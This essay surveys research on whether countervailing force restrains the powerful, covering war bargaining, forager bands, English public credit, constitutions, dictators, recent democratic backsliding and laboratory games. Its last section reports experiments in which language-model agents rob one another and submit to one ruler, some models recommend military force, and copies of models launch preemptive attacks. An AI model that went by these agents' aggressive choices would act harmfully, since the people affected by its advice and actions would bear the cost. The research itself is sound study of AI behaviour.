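Suppose two states share a province worth 1. The first holds a fifth of it and has an even chance of winning a war, so fighting is worth 0.5 to it, minus the value it puts on its losses. It is dissatisfied as long as that value is below 0.3. The second state can avoid war by offering more of the province, but it does not know how much the first would mind the losses. If the first values them at 0.05, it will accept nothing below 0.45. If it values them at 0.15, it will accept 0.35.

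Offering 0.45 guarantees peace and leaves the owner with 0.55. Offering 0.35 leaves it with 0.65 if the rival accepts, but only 0.4 if the rival fights, after subtracting the owner's war losses of 0.1. The lower offer is better for the owner on average if it thinks the chance of facing the more determined rival is below 40 percent. If that chance is 30 percent, the owner will make the lower offer, and war will follow 30 percent of the time.

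War between two states is least likely when each state's share of the disputed territory matches its strength, whether or not they are equally strong. If two equally strong states each hold half of a province, both can expect to end up worse off by fighting. The same is true if one state holds nine-tenths of the province and has a 90 percent chance of victory.

Powell's argument may explain why parity looks dangerous in the power-transition studies. A rising state usually gains strength faster than it gains territory or influence, so when it reaches parity it holds less than it could win by force. Parity that has lasted a long time should be safer, and a state that has suddenly become dominant could be very dangerous to neighbours that still hold much of what it wants.

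William Reed and colleagues tested the idea in *War, Power, and Bargaining* (2008) and found that a mismatch between power and benefits makes conflict more likely. Benefits are hard to measure, however. Researchers can measure troop numbers and steel production, but they have no direct measure of how well the existing order suits a government. They rely on stand-ins such as territory, trade or votes in the United Nations, and a poor stand-in could hide the effect or create a false one.

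### Peace that means submission

Studies like Bremer's generally follow the Correlates of War project, an academic database that counts a conflict as a war between states only if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths. A weak state that gives in without fighting therefore counts as being at peace.

In the autumn of 1939, the Soviet Union demanded military bases from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and all three agreed. It sent in more troops the following June and annexed the three countries in August 1940. The Soviet Union also demanded territory from Finland, which refused, fought for more than three months and lost about a tenth of its territory. The database records a war with Finland but none with the Baltic states, although only the Baltic states lost their independence.

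Fearon's model reconciles Bremer's finding that war is less likely between unequal states with the claim that the weak need protection. In the model, a state that expects to gain nothing by fighting will accept any demand, so a large inequality can produce both a very low risk of war and very harsh terms. At rough parity, the weaker side can refuse, which makes war possible but also means that the stronger side has to offer something.

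Nigel Lo, Barry Hashimoto and Dan Reiter found in *Ensuring Peace* (2008) that, from 1914 to 2001, peace between former enemies lasted longer when the victor had replaced the loser's government. A government that owes its position to a foreign army is unlikely to resume the war, even if its people want to.

Some peace between unequal states is probably voluntary. Canada has lived beside a much stronger neighbour for most of its history without giving up its laws or its elections. A count of wars cannot distinguish that relationship from Estonia's with the Soviet Union, which annexed it without a war in the summer of 1940. Researchers would need to record what weaker states gave up as well as whether they fought, much as Spirling did by measuring the terms of treaties. Few datasets on war record this.

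Submission did not spare the Baltic states from violence. Soviet police deported roughly 40,000 people from the three countries in June 1941, most of them to Siberia and other remote regions, and many died there. Finland resisted, and about 25,000 Finns died in the Winter War alone. Finland was also larger than any of the Baltic states and had forests, snow and a defensible border, so fighting might not have saved Estonia.

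## The record inside societies: foraging bands, constitutions and autocracies

Estonia's government had no means of harming Stalin in 1940. People who share a camp or a palace with a powerful man have more opportunity to harm him, because he has to eat, sleep and trust somebody. Hobbes's remark that the weakest can kill the strongest is most plausible in small groups, and anthropologists have studied whether the threat of being killed keeps the leaders of such groups modest.

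### Bands that turn on a bully

Many foraging and small farming societies have had no chief who could give orders. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), the American anthropologist Christopher Boehm compared reports on 48 small-scale societies and concluded that people maintained equality on purpose. Ambitious individuals still tried to dominate, and the others combined against them. Boehm called the result a *reverse dominance hierarchy*, because followers who act together dominate their leader. Anthropologists had previously explained equality mainly by ecological or social conditions, such as a shortage of goods worth hoarding, but Boehm found it in very different environments.

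Most of the sanctions were mild. When a man among the Hadza of Tanzania tried to get others to work for him, they let him see their amusement. Groups also criticised leaders, ignored their orders, deposed them or moved away from them. As a last resort, groups killed their leaders, which Boehm thought fairly easy where a leader has no bodyguards.

Hunting weapons made such killings less dangerous for the killers. James Woodburn, who lived among the Hadza, pointed out in *Egalitarian Societies* (1982) that any man could shoot a sleeping enemy with a poisoned arrow at little risk to himself. The biologist Paul Bingham argued in *Human Uniqueness* (1999) that a group also gains more from its numbers when its members can attack from a distance. If ten people fight a strong man hand to hand and can reach him only one at a time, the group suffers about as much harm as a single opponent would, so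 each member runs a tenth of the risk of a duel. If all ten can throw spears at once, the fight also ends ten times sooner, and each runs about a hundredth of the risk. In Weingast's game, this reduces the harm people expect from resisting, so they will resist even when they are unsure that others will help.

Boehm's survey is better evidence of how bands restrain leaders than of how often they succeed, because he did not choose the societies at random and many accounts of killings are stories that ethnographers heard years later. Boehm later recalled that colleagues resisted his interpretation at first, but he judged that most had come to accept it. David Erdal and Andrew Whiten agreed that people resist domination but thought each person was mainly defending his own share, without any collective rule over the leader. Equality in these societies was often limited to adult men.

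Lethal weapons alone do not guarantee the equality that Boehm described. Foragers on the Pacific coast of North America had spears and bows, but some of their societies had hereditary nobles and slaves. They caught and stored large quantities of salmon, so a chief could feed followers who protected him, and a discontented family could not easily leave a good fishing site. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki (2022) argued in *Human Social Organization during the Late Pleistocene* that such societies may have been common long before farming.

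### Lending money to the English Crown

A king with guards does not have to fear that any subject could kill him with a poisoned arrow, but he may need his subjects' money. The early Stuart kings of England used threats to get loans and repaid them late. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the principal, and the lenders had to wait until 1628 for repayment.

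North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, asked why lenders later came to trust the English government. A king who wants to borrow again has a reason to repay, but they thought this reason fails when he most needs money. Edward I seized the wealth of Jewish lenders once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. War has a similar effect, because a king who may lose his throne cares less about loans he could get in ten years. If a king owes 100 and future credit is worth 8 a year to him, a discount factor of 0.95 makes that credit worth 152, so he repays. If a dangerous war lowers the factor to 0.8, the credit is worth only 32 and he defaults.

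After the Revolution of 1688, the Crown could no longer change the terms of a loan without Parliament, where wealthy lenders had representatives. Parliament backed each long-term loan with a new tax earmarked for the interest, and judges no longer served at the king's pleasure. The Bank of England, founded in 1694, handled the government's loans and could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. Parliament also voted William III enough money for his war with France, which gave him less reason to seize property. North and Weingast thought the threat of removal also helped preserve the settlement, since the English had dethroned two kings in forty years.

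Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697 and £54 million in 1720. The interest on new long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to 3 percent in the 1730s. The amounts are more persuasive than the rates, because the series of rates begins five years after the Revolution and has no earlier loans for comparison. The 14 percent was what lenders charged the reformed government.

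Sussman and Yafeh, in *Constitutions and Commitment: Evidence on the Relation between Institutions and the Cost of Capital*, found that the risk premium on British debt stayed high and even rose in the decades after 1688. For much of the eighteenth century, rates moved with wars and political instability. In *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996), Gregory Clark had found no break around 1688 in private returns on land or on rent charges, which are fixed yearly payments secured on land. If owners had feared that the Stuarts would take their estates, they should have demanded higher returns before the Revolution than after it. Clark's result suggests that private property was already fairly safe, but it is weaker evidence about the safety of lending directly to the king.

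David Stasavage argued in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe* (2002) and later work that having several offices with vetoes protects lenders only if the lenders have enough influence over one of them. Many holders of British government debt supported the Whigs, and he found that borrowing was cheaper when Whigs were in control than when Tories were. On this view, a parliament full of landowners who resented being taxed to pay bondholders could have been as dangerous to bondholders as a king. In *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012), Cox accepts that some of the reforms North and Weingast emphasised had precedents, but argues that 1688 was still important because of other reforms.

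Force mattered too, though less simply than North and Weingast suggest. They write that a standing army, had one existed, would have been under the Crown's control, and that England might then have followed the same path as France and Spain. James II did have a standing army in 1688, larger than the force William brought from the Netherlands, but he could not control it. Several senior officers, including John Churchill, went over to William, and James fled without fighting a major battle.

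### How long written limits last

England's settlement was unusually durable. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) traced 792 national constitutions introduced since 1789. By 2006 governments had replaced 518 and suspended another 82. The average constitution lasted 17 years, with regional averages of 32 years in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. Only 19 percent were expected to last fifty years. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by the same authors, reported that half last more than nineteen years.

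Constitutional checks rest on the assumption that the main threat is a ruler who wants more power than the constitution allows. Such a ruler may obey the constitution, amend it, persuade a court to reinterpret it, or discard it. In 1937 Brazil's constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election, so he declared it void and issued another. Coups and defeat in war make it more likely that a constitution will be discarded.

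A constitution that was relatively easy to amend had a 70 percent chance of lasting fifty years, against 13 percent for one that was hard to amend. Constitutions also lasted longer where courts could review laws. Public approval, through a referendum or an elected assembly, helped constitutions last in democracies but not in autocracies. Ease of amendment is estimated from each constitution's procedures, so the contrast does not simply mean that stable countries amend more often.

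However, a constitution's survival does not prove that it restrained anybody. In the 1990s, presidents of Brazil and Argentina won amendments that let them run again, and Elkins and colleagues count those constitutions as survivors. A flexible constitution may last because a ruler can remove the limits that bother him by amending it. The Dominican Republic, by contrast, had 29 constitutions after 1844, but by their account its government remained authoritarian throughout.

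Elkins and colleagues argue that the prestige of Mexico's 1917 constitution has led its presidents to obey a one-term limit, and they offer this as a case of real restraint. The one exception came when Congress changed the rule so that Álvaro Obregón could return. He won the 1928 election, but an assassin killed him before he took office, and Mexico restored the full ban in 1933. For most of the century, a single party supplied every president, and its ambitious members had good reason to insist that each one leave after six years. Both belief in the rule and the interests of those waiting for office favored the limit, so the case cannot show which of them restrained presidents.

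### When one party holds every branch

Madison expected politicians to defend the branch they served in, but Levinson and Pildes argued in 2006 that politicians mostly defend their party. Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz tested part of this argument in *Divided Government and Congressional Investigations* (2008). They found that in the half-century after 1953, congressional committees investigated the executive more when the president belonged to the other party.

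The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Parties, not Powers?* (2021) accepts that a majority in Congress rarely asserts its rights against a president of its own party, but calls the general claim somewhat overstated because politicians have loyalties besides party. In *The Merits of Faction*, Elinson questions whether an opposing party in Congress restrains the president. Divided government has become more common and the parties have moved further apart, which should have made Congress a stronger check, yet scholars still worry that presidents are outstripping it. Congressional hearings are also easier to count than changes in what a president does.

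In 2025 Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress. The Trump administration withheld money that Congress had voted to spend, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's own auditor, found several violations of the law. As Levinson and Pildes would have predicted, the Republican majorities did not make the administration release the money, and in July they cancelled about $9 billion of spending at its request.

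The Supreme Court, which controls neither money nor troops, did more. In February 2026 it ruled that a 1977 emergency-powers law did not authorise the president's broadest tariffs. Three judges appointed by Republican presidents were in the majority. The administration stopped collecting those tariffs but immediately announced others under a different law. Obeying the ruling therefore meant giving up much less than it might have, so this was a mild test of the court's authority.

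### Dictators and their allies

Dictators rarely face an independent court or a free election. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), recorded how they lost power between 1946 and 2008. Of the 303 who fell by non-constitutional means, insiders removed 205. Popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure to democratise 30, assassins 20 and foreign intervention 16. The median dictator lasted about three and a half years. Other datasets define their cases differently and give different totals, but *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports one in which coups also account for more than half of irregular exits.

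Svolik models the relationship between a dictator and his allies in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009). The allies helped him to power and expect a share of it, but he can use his position to take more. They try to deter him by threatening a coup, but they cannot see everything he does.

Suppose a dictator's allies would gain 10 from a successful coup and lose 20 from a failed one. A coup is then worth attempting only if its chance of success is above two-thirds. Suppose that chance starts at 80 percent and falls by 5 points with each regiment or ministry the dictator quietly takes over. If the allies have a 40 percent chance of noticing each takeover before he completes it, and respond with a coup when they do, he has a 22 percent chance of completing three. Three takeovers would lower a coup's chance of success to 65 percent, and his allies would then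 tolerate whatever he did next. Svolik calls a dictatorship *contested* while the threat of a coup is credible and *established* once it no longer is. The model fits a pattern in which most dictators fall quickly and a few rule for decades.

Most dictatorships have institutions that look like limits on the ruler. Boix and Svolik (2009) report that the share with a legislature fell below 60 percent only in the mid-1970s, and that between 80 and 90 percent had at least one political party from 1950 to 1990. They argue that regular meetings let the ruler's allies see what he is doing, so that a false rumour is less likely to set off a coup. These institutions stop working when the allies can no longer credibly threaten to rebel.

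China may be an example. When Svolik published his book, he could cite it as a dictatorship in which leaders changed regularly and by rule. In 2018 its legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to 2, and Xi Jinping began a third term in 2023. By then he had purged rival networks in the party and the army. Outsiders cannot measure how credible the threat of a coup was in 2012 or 2018, so supporters of Svolik's theory have to rely partly on the abolition of the term limit as evidence that the threat was gone.

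An outside enemy can make power-sharing more or less likely. Jack Paine, another political scientist, shows in a model that whether a ruler and his allies close ranks against a rebellion depends on how the allies would fare under the rebels. If they would do well, a strong rebellion makes sharing power less likely.

Even when the threat of a coup restrains a ruler, it protects only the people who could carry one out, as in Myerson's model. A general may keep his office and wealth while the police torture peasants.

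### What stopped elected leaders, and what didn't

Elected leaders more often dismantle checks by legal steps, which political scientists call *executive aggrandizement*. They fill courts with loyalists, change electoral rules and extend their own terms. In *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (2025), Marina Nord and colleagues used expert ratings of countries since 1900 and found that 52 percent of declines in democracy were reversed, and 73 percent of those in the last thirty years. Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr objected in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025) that most recent recoveries did not last. Both findings can be correct, since a country that votes out one such leader may elect another.

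In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, which the opposition controlled. Within hours, 190 of its 300 members, including 18 from Yoon's party, reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. Commanders later testified that they had been ordered to drag members out and had not done so. Yoon lifted martial law before dawn, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. The judges credited the citizens who had resisted and the soldiers and police who had been slow to obey.

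Brazil's former president Jair Bolsonaro also depended on officers who would not cooperate. After he lost the 2022 election, he and the heads of the armed forces discussed a decree to overturn the result, but the commanders of the army and air force refused to support it. In September 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison for plotting a coup.

In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele's party won two-thirds of the legislature in 2021 and immediately replaced the judges of the constitutional chamber. The new judges allowed him to run again despite a ban on immediate re-election, and he won about 85 percent of the vote in 2024. In January 2025 the legislature made the constitution easier to amend, and in July it abolished presidential term limits by 57 votes to 3. The army and police backed him, and much of the public was grateful for the fall in gang violence. Voters'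 belief in his legitimacy helped him remove restraints on his power.

Poland's Law and Justice party took over much of the judiciary after 2015. The European Union withheld billions of euros, which had some effect on the party's laws, but the party lost its majority only when voters turned out in record numbers in October 2023. The next government found the changes hard to reverse, partly because presidents allied with Law and Justice could veto its bills.

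The Korean and Brazilian officers withheld the force that their presidents needed and did not have to fight them, so these cases fit the cost version of the claim better than the strict one. The officers may have acted from loyalty to the constitution or from fear of a trial. Korean courts had convicted two former presidents, Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae-woo, in 1996 for a coup they had led as generals, so Korean officers knew that a failed attempt might end in conviction. An officer who weighs that risk is making the calculation that Dragu and Polborn describe.

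Hobbes guessed that few people keep an inconvenient promise out of pride or principle, and presidential term limits give a rough way to count them. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg et al., 2020) found that about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their allowed terms since 2000 tried to stay on. About two-thirds of the attempts succeeded. Most of the failed attempts met widespread popular resistance, and courts seldom stopped an attempt. The other two-thirds of presidents did not try, but some of them must have expected to fail, so the share who left out of principle is smaller than two-thirds by an unknown amount.

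Adam Przeworski counted 544 changes of power through elections and 577 through coups between 1788 and 2008. He has suggested that the losers can infer from a vote roughly how a fight would end, because the larger side would usually win. If that is why they accept defeat, elections depend on force, and losers would have less reason to accept the results if numbers stopped deciding fights, for example because machines had replaced a ruler's soldiers and officials. But Przeworski also found, in *Acquiring the Habit of Changing Governments through Elections* (2015), that the first peaceful handover is the hardest and that later ones come more easily. The larger side has no greater advantage in a fight at the fourth handover than at the first, but by then the losers have seen earlier losers survive and return to office.

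## Laboratory experiments with people

In experiments with strangers and small sums of money, researchers can remove one side's power to punish, keep the rest of the situation the same, and watch how the other side behaves. Nobody can rerun the Korean and Brazilian crises without the courts to find out why the officers refused their presidents.

### Taking away the veto

In the *ultimatum game*, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money with a stranger. If the stranger accepts, they divide it as proposed, and if the stranger refuses, both get nothing. In the *dictator game*, the stranger has to take whatever the other person gives. The power to refuse is a small countervailing force, so comparing the two games shows how much generosity depends on that power.

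Robert Forsythe and colleagues had students play the ultimatum and dictator games for real money in *Fairness in Simple Bargaining Experiments* (1994). Ultimatum proposers offered a little under half of ten dollars on average, while dictators gave a little under a quarter. About a fifth of the dictators kept everything, and about as many gave half. The results were much the same when the stake was five dollars. If proposers cared only about fairness, they would have offered the same amount in both games. Many proposers must therefore have been trying to avoid a refusal.

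Surveys of many experiments find a smaller gap. Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues (2004) combined 37 papers on the ultimatum game and found an average offer of 40 percent. Christoph Engel's *Dictator Games: A Meta Study* (2011) covers more than 600 versions of the dictator game, in which people gave 28 percent on average. About 36 percent of dictators gave nothing, 17 percent gave half and 5 percent gave everything. By these figures, the veto accounts for roughly 12 of the 40 points, though the experiments differed in their rules and participants. In Forsythe's comparison, it accounts for about half of the average offer.

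Giving in dictator games, where the recipient cannot refuse the split, looks like restraint without force, but much of it depends on details of the game. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues (1994) ran a version in which not even the experimenter could learn what a particular dictator had given, and about two-thirds gave nothing. John List (2007) gave two players five dollars each and let one of them, the dictator, share an extra five dollars with the other. In this version, 71 percent of dictators gave something. When they could also take up to five dollars from the other player, only 10 percent gave anything, and more than 40 percent took all five. But when both players had worked for their money, about two-thirds of dictators neither gave nor took.

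A dominant actor can usually take as well as give, so List's version of the game is closer to its position than the standard one. His results suggest that many people respect what others have earned even when no one can stop them from taking it, but that few are generous beyond that.

Having a weak veto can leave a person worse off than having none. *Less Power or Powerless?* (2008), by Michel Handgraaf and colleagues, studied a game in which a proposer offers to split a sum and a recipient can refuse. The researchers varied how much a refusal would reduce both players' payoffs. Proposers offered less as the recipient's power to hurt them shrank, but offered more again when the recipient had no power at all. The paper found that complete powerlessness made proposers feel responsible for the recipient. They behaved as Hume thought people ought to behave toward powerless creatures, though only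 small sums were at stake. Recipients did not foresee this and preferred having a little power to having none.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Dictators in these games have promised nothing, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence about agreements. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested promises in *Promises and Partnership* (2006). One student, A, could end the game with five dollars for each player or let another student, B, decide. If A let B decide, B could take 14 dollars and leave A with nothing, or take 10 dollars and give A a five-in-six chance of 12. If A received nothing, A could not tell whether B had taken the 14 dollars or the die roll had been unlucky.

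When the players could not communicate, 44 percent of the Bs chose the option that helped A. When B could first send A a written message, 67 percent did. Of the 24 Bs who promised to help, 18 kept their word, although breaking it would have earned them four dollars more and nobody could have punished them. Some of them would probably have helped without promising, but that cannot explain why helping became more common overall. The result contradicts the strict claim that only countervailing force restrains a dominant actor, at least when four dollars are at stake. Still, six of the 24 broke their promises, and a weaker party cannot tell in advance whether its partner will do the same.

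### Unequal strength

Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, asked whether people settle less often when one of them is much stronger. In their main experiment, 288 students in Munich played 30 rounds with changing partners. Two players bargained over a prize worth about 11 euros. If they failed to agree, they fought by buying "effort", and each player's chance of winning the whole prize equalled their share of the total effort. A unit of effort cost the two players 4 and 5 points in nearly equal pairs, and 2 and 7 points in very unequal pairs. If both played well, the stronger player in a very unequal pair would win about 78 percent of the time, and the two would spend about a third of the prize's value on effort, compared with about half in nearly equal pairs.

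Half of the students received a proposed settlement that reflected their strengths, and each could accept or reject it. The proposal was 305 points to 244 in nearly equal pairs and 427 to 122 in unequal ones. In the other half, the two students in each pair named their demands at the same time and fought if the demands totaled more than the prize.

| How the players bargained | Fights in nearly equal pairs | Fights in very unequal pairs |
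|---|---|---|
| They voted on a proposed settlement | 34% | 36% |
| They named their own demands | 27% | 53% |

Unequal strength made no significant difference when someone else proposed suitable terms, but it doubled the rate of fighting when the players had to find terms themselves. Nearly equal players could aim for an even split, and 46 percent of those pairs reached one, compared with fewer than 1 percent of unequal pairs. Showing unequal players a suggested division hardly helped, and they still fought 51 percent of the time. Herbst and colleagues suspect that the more people differ in strength, the more they disagree about what is appropriate or who would win.

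Weaker players rejected 33 percent of the proposals of 122 points, although they could expect only about 27 points from fighting. In the unequal pairs that agreed on their own demands, the stronger player received 312 points on average, slightly less than stronger players earned by fighting. The weaker player received 178, compared with about 3 from fighting. Almost all the savings from avoiding a fight therefore went to the weaker player, because the stronger player could not have peace without the weaker player's consent. This resembles the case in Powell's model in which the weaker state keeps the savings.

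In other versions, the researchers kept the old proposal but changed the players' strengths. Nearly equal players who were offered only 122 points refused 62 percent of the time. Much stronger players who were offered only 305 refused 45 percent of the time. Both results fit Powell's argument about mismatches between power and possessions.

Other bargaining experiments have found weaker effects of inequality. Katri Sieberg and colleagues (2013) had pairs exchange offers over a shrinking prize, with a lottery if they failed to agree, and found no clear relationship between unequal power and early agreement.

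### When one side is about to grow stronger

The players in Munich kept the same strengths throughout a round, but Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested Fearon's model of shifting power with 72 students. In every period, player A proposed how to divide a dollar with player B. If B refused, both paid 20 cents and a lottery awarded one of them the whole dollar in that period and every later one. B had a 70 percent chance of winning the lottery in the first period and a 30 percent chance afterwards. After each period, the computer decided at random whether the game continued, with a 30 percent chance of another period in one version and a 70 percent chance in the other.

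In the longer game, fighting immediately was worth about $2.13 to B. Accepting the whole first dollar and then whatever A would offer later was worth about $1.56, so a self-interested B should have refused every first offer. In the shorter game, B should have accepted 73 cents.

After some practice, Bs rejected 61 percent of first offers of at least 70 cents in the longer game and 35 percent in the shorter one. Across all first offers, the difference was smaller, at 63 percent against 51 percent, and could be due to chance. In the first half of the sessions, the overall rejection rates were nearly the same. Even in the shorter game, where the model predicts peace, Bs rejected about half of first offers, partly because As offered only 63 cents on average. The experiment therefore supports the model's prediction about what makes conflict more likely, but not its prediction that people will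 settle whenever they can.

Caring about the future helps the landowner in the valley keep her word, but in Tingley's game it gave B a reason to fight before A grew stronger. In a different game, Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas independently found that a longer expected future increased conflict.

In a laboratory game about political bargaining, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014, *The Political Coase Theorem*) found that players reached better joint outcomes when they had more ways to make binding promises, although only large improvements in their ability to commit had a significant effect.

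### Theft and protection

Benjamin Powell and Bart Wilson simulated Hobbes's state of nature in the laboratory in *An Experimental Investigation of Hobbesian Jungles* (2008). Participants could use resources to steal from others or to guard against theft, and no authority protected anyone's property. Stealing only transfers wealth, so the resources used for theft and guarding are lost to the group.

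An experiment gives some support to Hobbes's doubt that people could protect themselves merely by banding together. In *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, Smith, Skarbek and Wilson gave participants a commodity that they could use to earn money, plunder others or protect themselves. Some could form groups and pool their resources. The groups did not increase cooperation and may have made conflict worse.

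Communication worked better in *Trust and Communication in a Property Rights Dilemma* (Ahn, Balafoutas and colleagues, 2016), which compared groups that could exchange free-form messages with groups that could not. Most people who could talk put far less into theft, and most of their groups wasted much less. These participants could build trust and agree to protect one another's property cheaply, although they had no sovereign and Hobbes would have expected their words to count for little without one.

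*Competition or Collusion* reports an experiment in which some participants were elites who could collect tribute from others, called peasants. Elites with limited access to the peasants fought each other much less, but took more tribute, than elites with greater access.

### Resisting a leader who divides his victims

Weingast's game, in which a leader can rob one group and share the proceeds with another, has become the standard laboratory test of collective resistance. In *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (Cason and Mui 2007), participants played it once with each partner. Without communication, leaders left both responders alone 7 percent of the time. When the responders could tell each other whether they intended to resist, the figure rose to between 25 and 37 percent, depending on whether they talked before or after the leader acted.

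The responders' messages were not binding, and a purely selfish responder who benefited from the robbery should never have opposed the leader. Some participants were evidently willing to pay to stop a leader from robbing somebody else. Mary Rigdon and Adam Smith replicated the effect of communication in 2010. Even so, leaders robbed at least one responder in most games, and leaders who could read the messages used them to choose their victims.

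Weingast had expected repetition to solve the problem. In later experiments, Cason and Mui found that it reduced divide-and-rule, but that leaders still chose it at least half the time. Leaders remembered which beneficiaries had resisted and robbed them next. When Cason and Mui randomly reassigned the responders' labels every period, so that leaders could no longer recognise who had resisted, beneficiaries became significantly more likely to help the victim, and joint resistance occurred more often.

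In other versions, responders could privately signal whether they planned to resist. The beneficiary's signal mattered most, and it predicted joint resistance better than the pair's past behaviour. Messages reduced divide-and-rule even among players who met repeatedly, and in single encounters they worked at least as well as repeated play without messages. They left the responders' payoffs and power unchanged but altered each one's estimate of the chance that the other would resist. The cost version of the claim therefore needs to count secrecy and communication among the sources of countervailing force, since a leader who can watch his opponents can defeat them one at a time.

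### What small games leave out

People may refuse a bad offer out of anger because refusing costs them little. Steffen Andersen and colleagues tested this in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011) by having villagers in northeast India divide sums of up to 20,000 rupees, about 1,600 hours of local wages. One player proposed a split, and if the other refused it, both got nothing. At the highest stakes almost nobody refused, even when offered a small share. Experiments with smaller stakes may therefore exaggerate how well a veto protects the weak when using it would ruin them too.

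Participants also know that researchers are watching them. Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer (2013) gave strangers at Las Vegas bus stops some casino chips and a chance to share them with another person, without saying that it was an experiment. Nobody shared. But people do not always behave worse when they don't know they are being studied. Alain Cohn and colleagues (2019) handed more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets to employees at banks, hotels and other institutions in 40 countries. The employees contacted the owners of 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with money.

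Most participants in these experiments were students, who gave less than older adults in Engel's survey. They also mostly decided alone, whereas governments and companies decide in groups. In *Do groups fight more*, Ke, Morath and Seelos (2023) found that people chose conflict more often when they would enter it as part of a group, even with the expected gains from fighting held constant. Studies of individuals may therefore underestimate how often organisations fight.

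Every laboratory game also had an enforcer, the experimenter, who made sure that a dictator could divide only the money provided, that the winner of a lottery got paid and that nobody hurt anyone. In Tingley's game, the winner owned the dollar in every later period, but only until the computer ended the game a few minutes later. The loser then got a new partner and a new chance to win.

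## Experiments with AI agents as rivals and as checks on one another

Researchers have recently run similar games with computer programs as the players. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. A *language-model agent* is a program that repeatedly asks such a model what to do next and carries out the answer. Agents cost little to run, so a researcher can run hundreds of games in which only one condition differs. These experiments can help show how AI systems respond to a stronger rival and whether several of them would restrain one another.

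### An early simulation of Hobbes

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Leviathan*, put nine agents running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into a simulated world where food was scarce. Each agent began with 2 units of food and 10 of land, ate one unit of food a day, and could farm, trade, rob or donate. An agent facing a robber could resist or submit. The agents fought a lot at first, but in all four runs with the standard settings they ended up under a single ruler.

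This resembles Hobbes's account, but the rules made any other ending unlikely. Submission was permanent, and an agent that submitted brought all its subordinates under the new master. The number of independent agents could only fall, so eight submissions were enough to leave one ruler. Subordinates could not refuse a master's robberies or change masters. The simulation therefore left out joining others against the strongest, the option that matters most to balance-of-power theory.

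The simulation kept Hobbes's premise of near-equality, since an agent two standard deviations stronger than average would beat an average one only about 60 percent of the time.

Later studies have used newer models, compared several of them, and changed one condition at a time. They found that models often behave very differently from one another in the same situation.

### Advising a state that faces a rising power

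In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for foreign policy advice. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the Chinese model Qwen2 72B. Experts wrote 400 scenarios, 100 of them about alliances, and the researchers inserted the names of different countries to produce more than 66,000 questions.

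In one alliance scenario, a rising state has been building up its forces and founding regional institutions that challenge the dominant great power. The model has to advise one of the rising state's neighbours, such as Japan if the rising state is China. The neighbour can balance against the rising state for fear that it will dominate the region, or bandwagon with it in the hope of a more favourable world order, which is bandwagoning for gain, as Schweller describes it, rather than from fear. The question does not describe the neighbour's strength, so the model has to infer it from the country's name.

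All seven models recommended balancing most often to each of the five powers the study examined closely: the United States, China, Britain, India and Russia. But every alliance question paired balancing with just one alternative, either bandwagoning, buck-passing or *power maximization* (an aggressive attempt to become the dominant power). A model that answered at random would therefore choose balancing half the time and each alternative about a sixth of the time, if the alternatives came up equally often. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that this design partly explains the result.

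Power maximization was usually the least common recommendation, except when Qwen2 72B advised China, the United States or India. Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended buck-passing more than the other models did. For Russia, bandwagoning was the second most common recommendation from three of the seven models.

In another scenario, a state considers its border treaty unequal, wants the resources in the disputed area, and believes that its forces there could at least match its neighbour's. The model must advise it either to accept the treaty or to occupy the area and renegotiate. Across all the questions that offered a choice between using force and not, the models mostly advised against force. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smaller of two Llama models from Meta recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, India or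 Russia. The pattern was much the same when Jensen and colleagues used only the scenarios that applied to all five countries, so the country's name affected the advice.

These tests date from December 2024, and developers have since released several generations of models. They also measure only what a model recommends in a single answer, with no opponent to respond.

### Games between copies of one model

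In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had LLM agents play a game in which each agent chose every round to attack or do nothing. The prompt ranked the outcomes without giving numbers. Attacking while the other agent did nothing was best, followed by peace, then mutual attack, then doing nothing while the other attacked. The game ended after the first attack, so a victim could never retaliate, as in Fearon's example of two gunslingers.

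In the baseline version, two agents played without communicating and did not know how many rounds there would be. Each of the other versions changed one feature, by adding a third agent, announcing that there would be exactly ten rounds, or letting the agents send each other non-binding messages. Every game ended after at most ten rounds, so the announcement changed only what the agents knew. Copies of the same model played each other, and each model played 20 games of each version. The table gives the percentage of games in which at least one agent attacked.

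| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini (Google) | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini (OpenAI) | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
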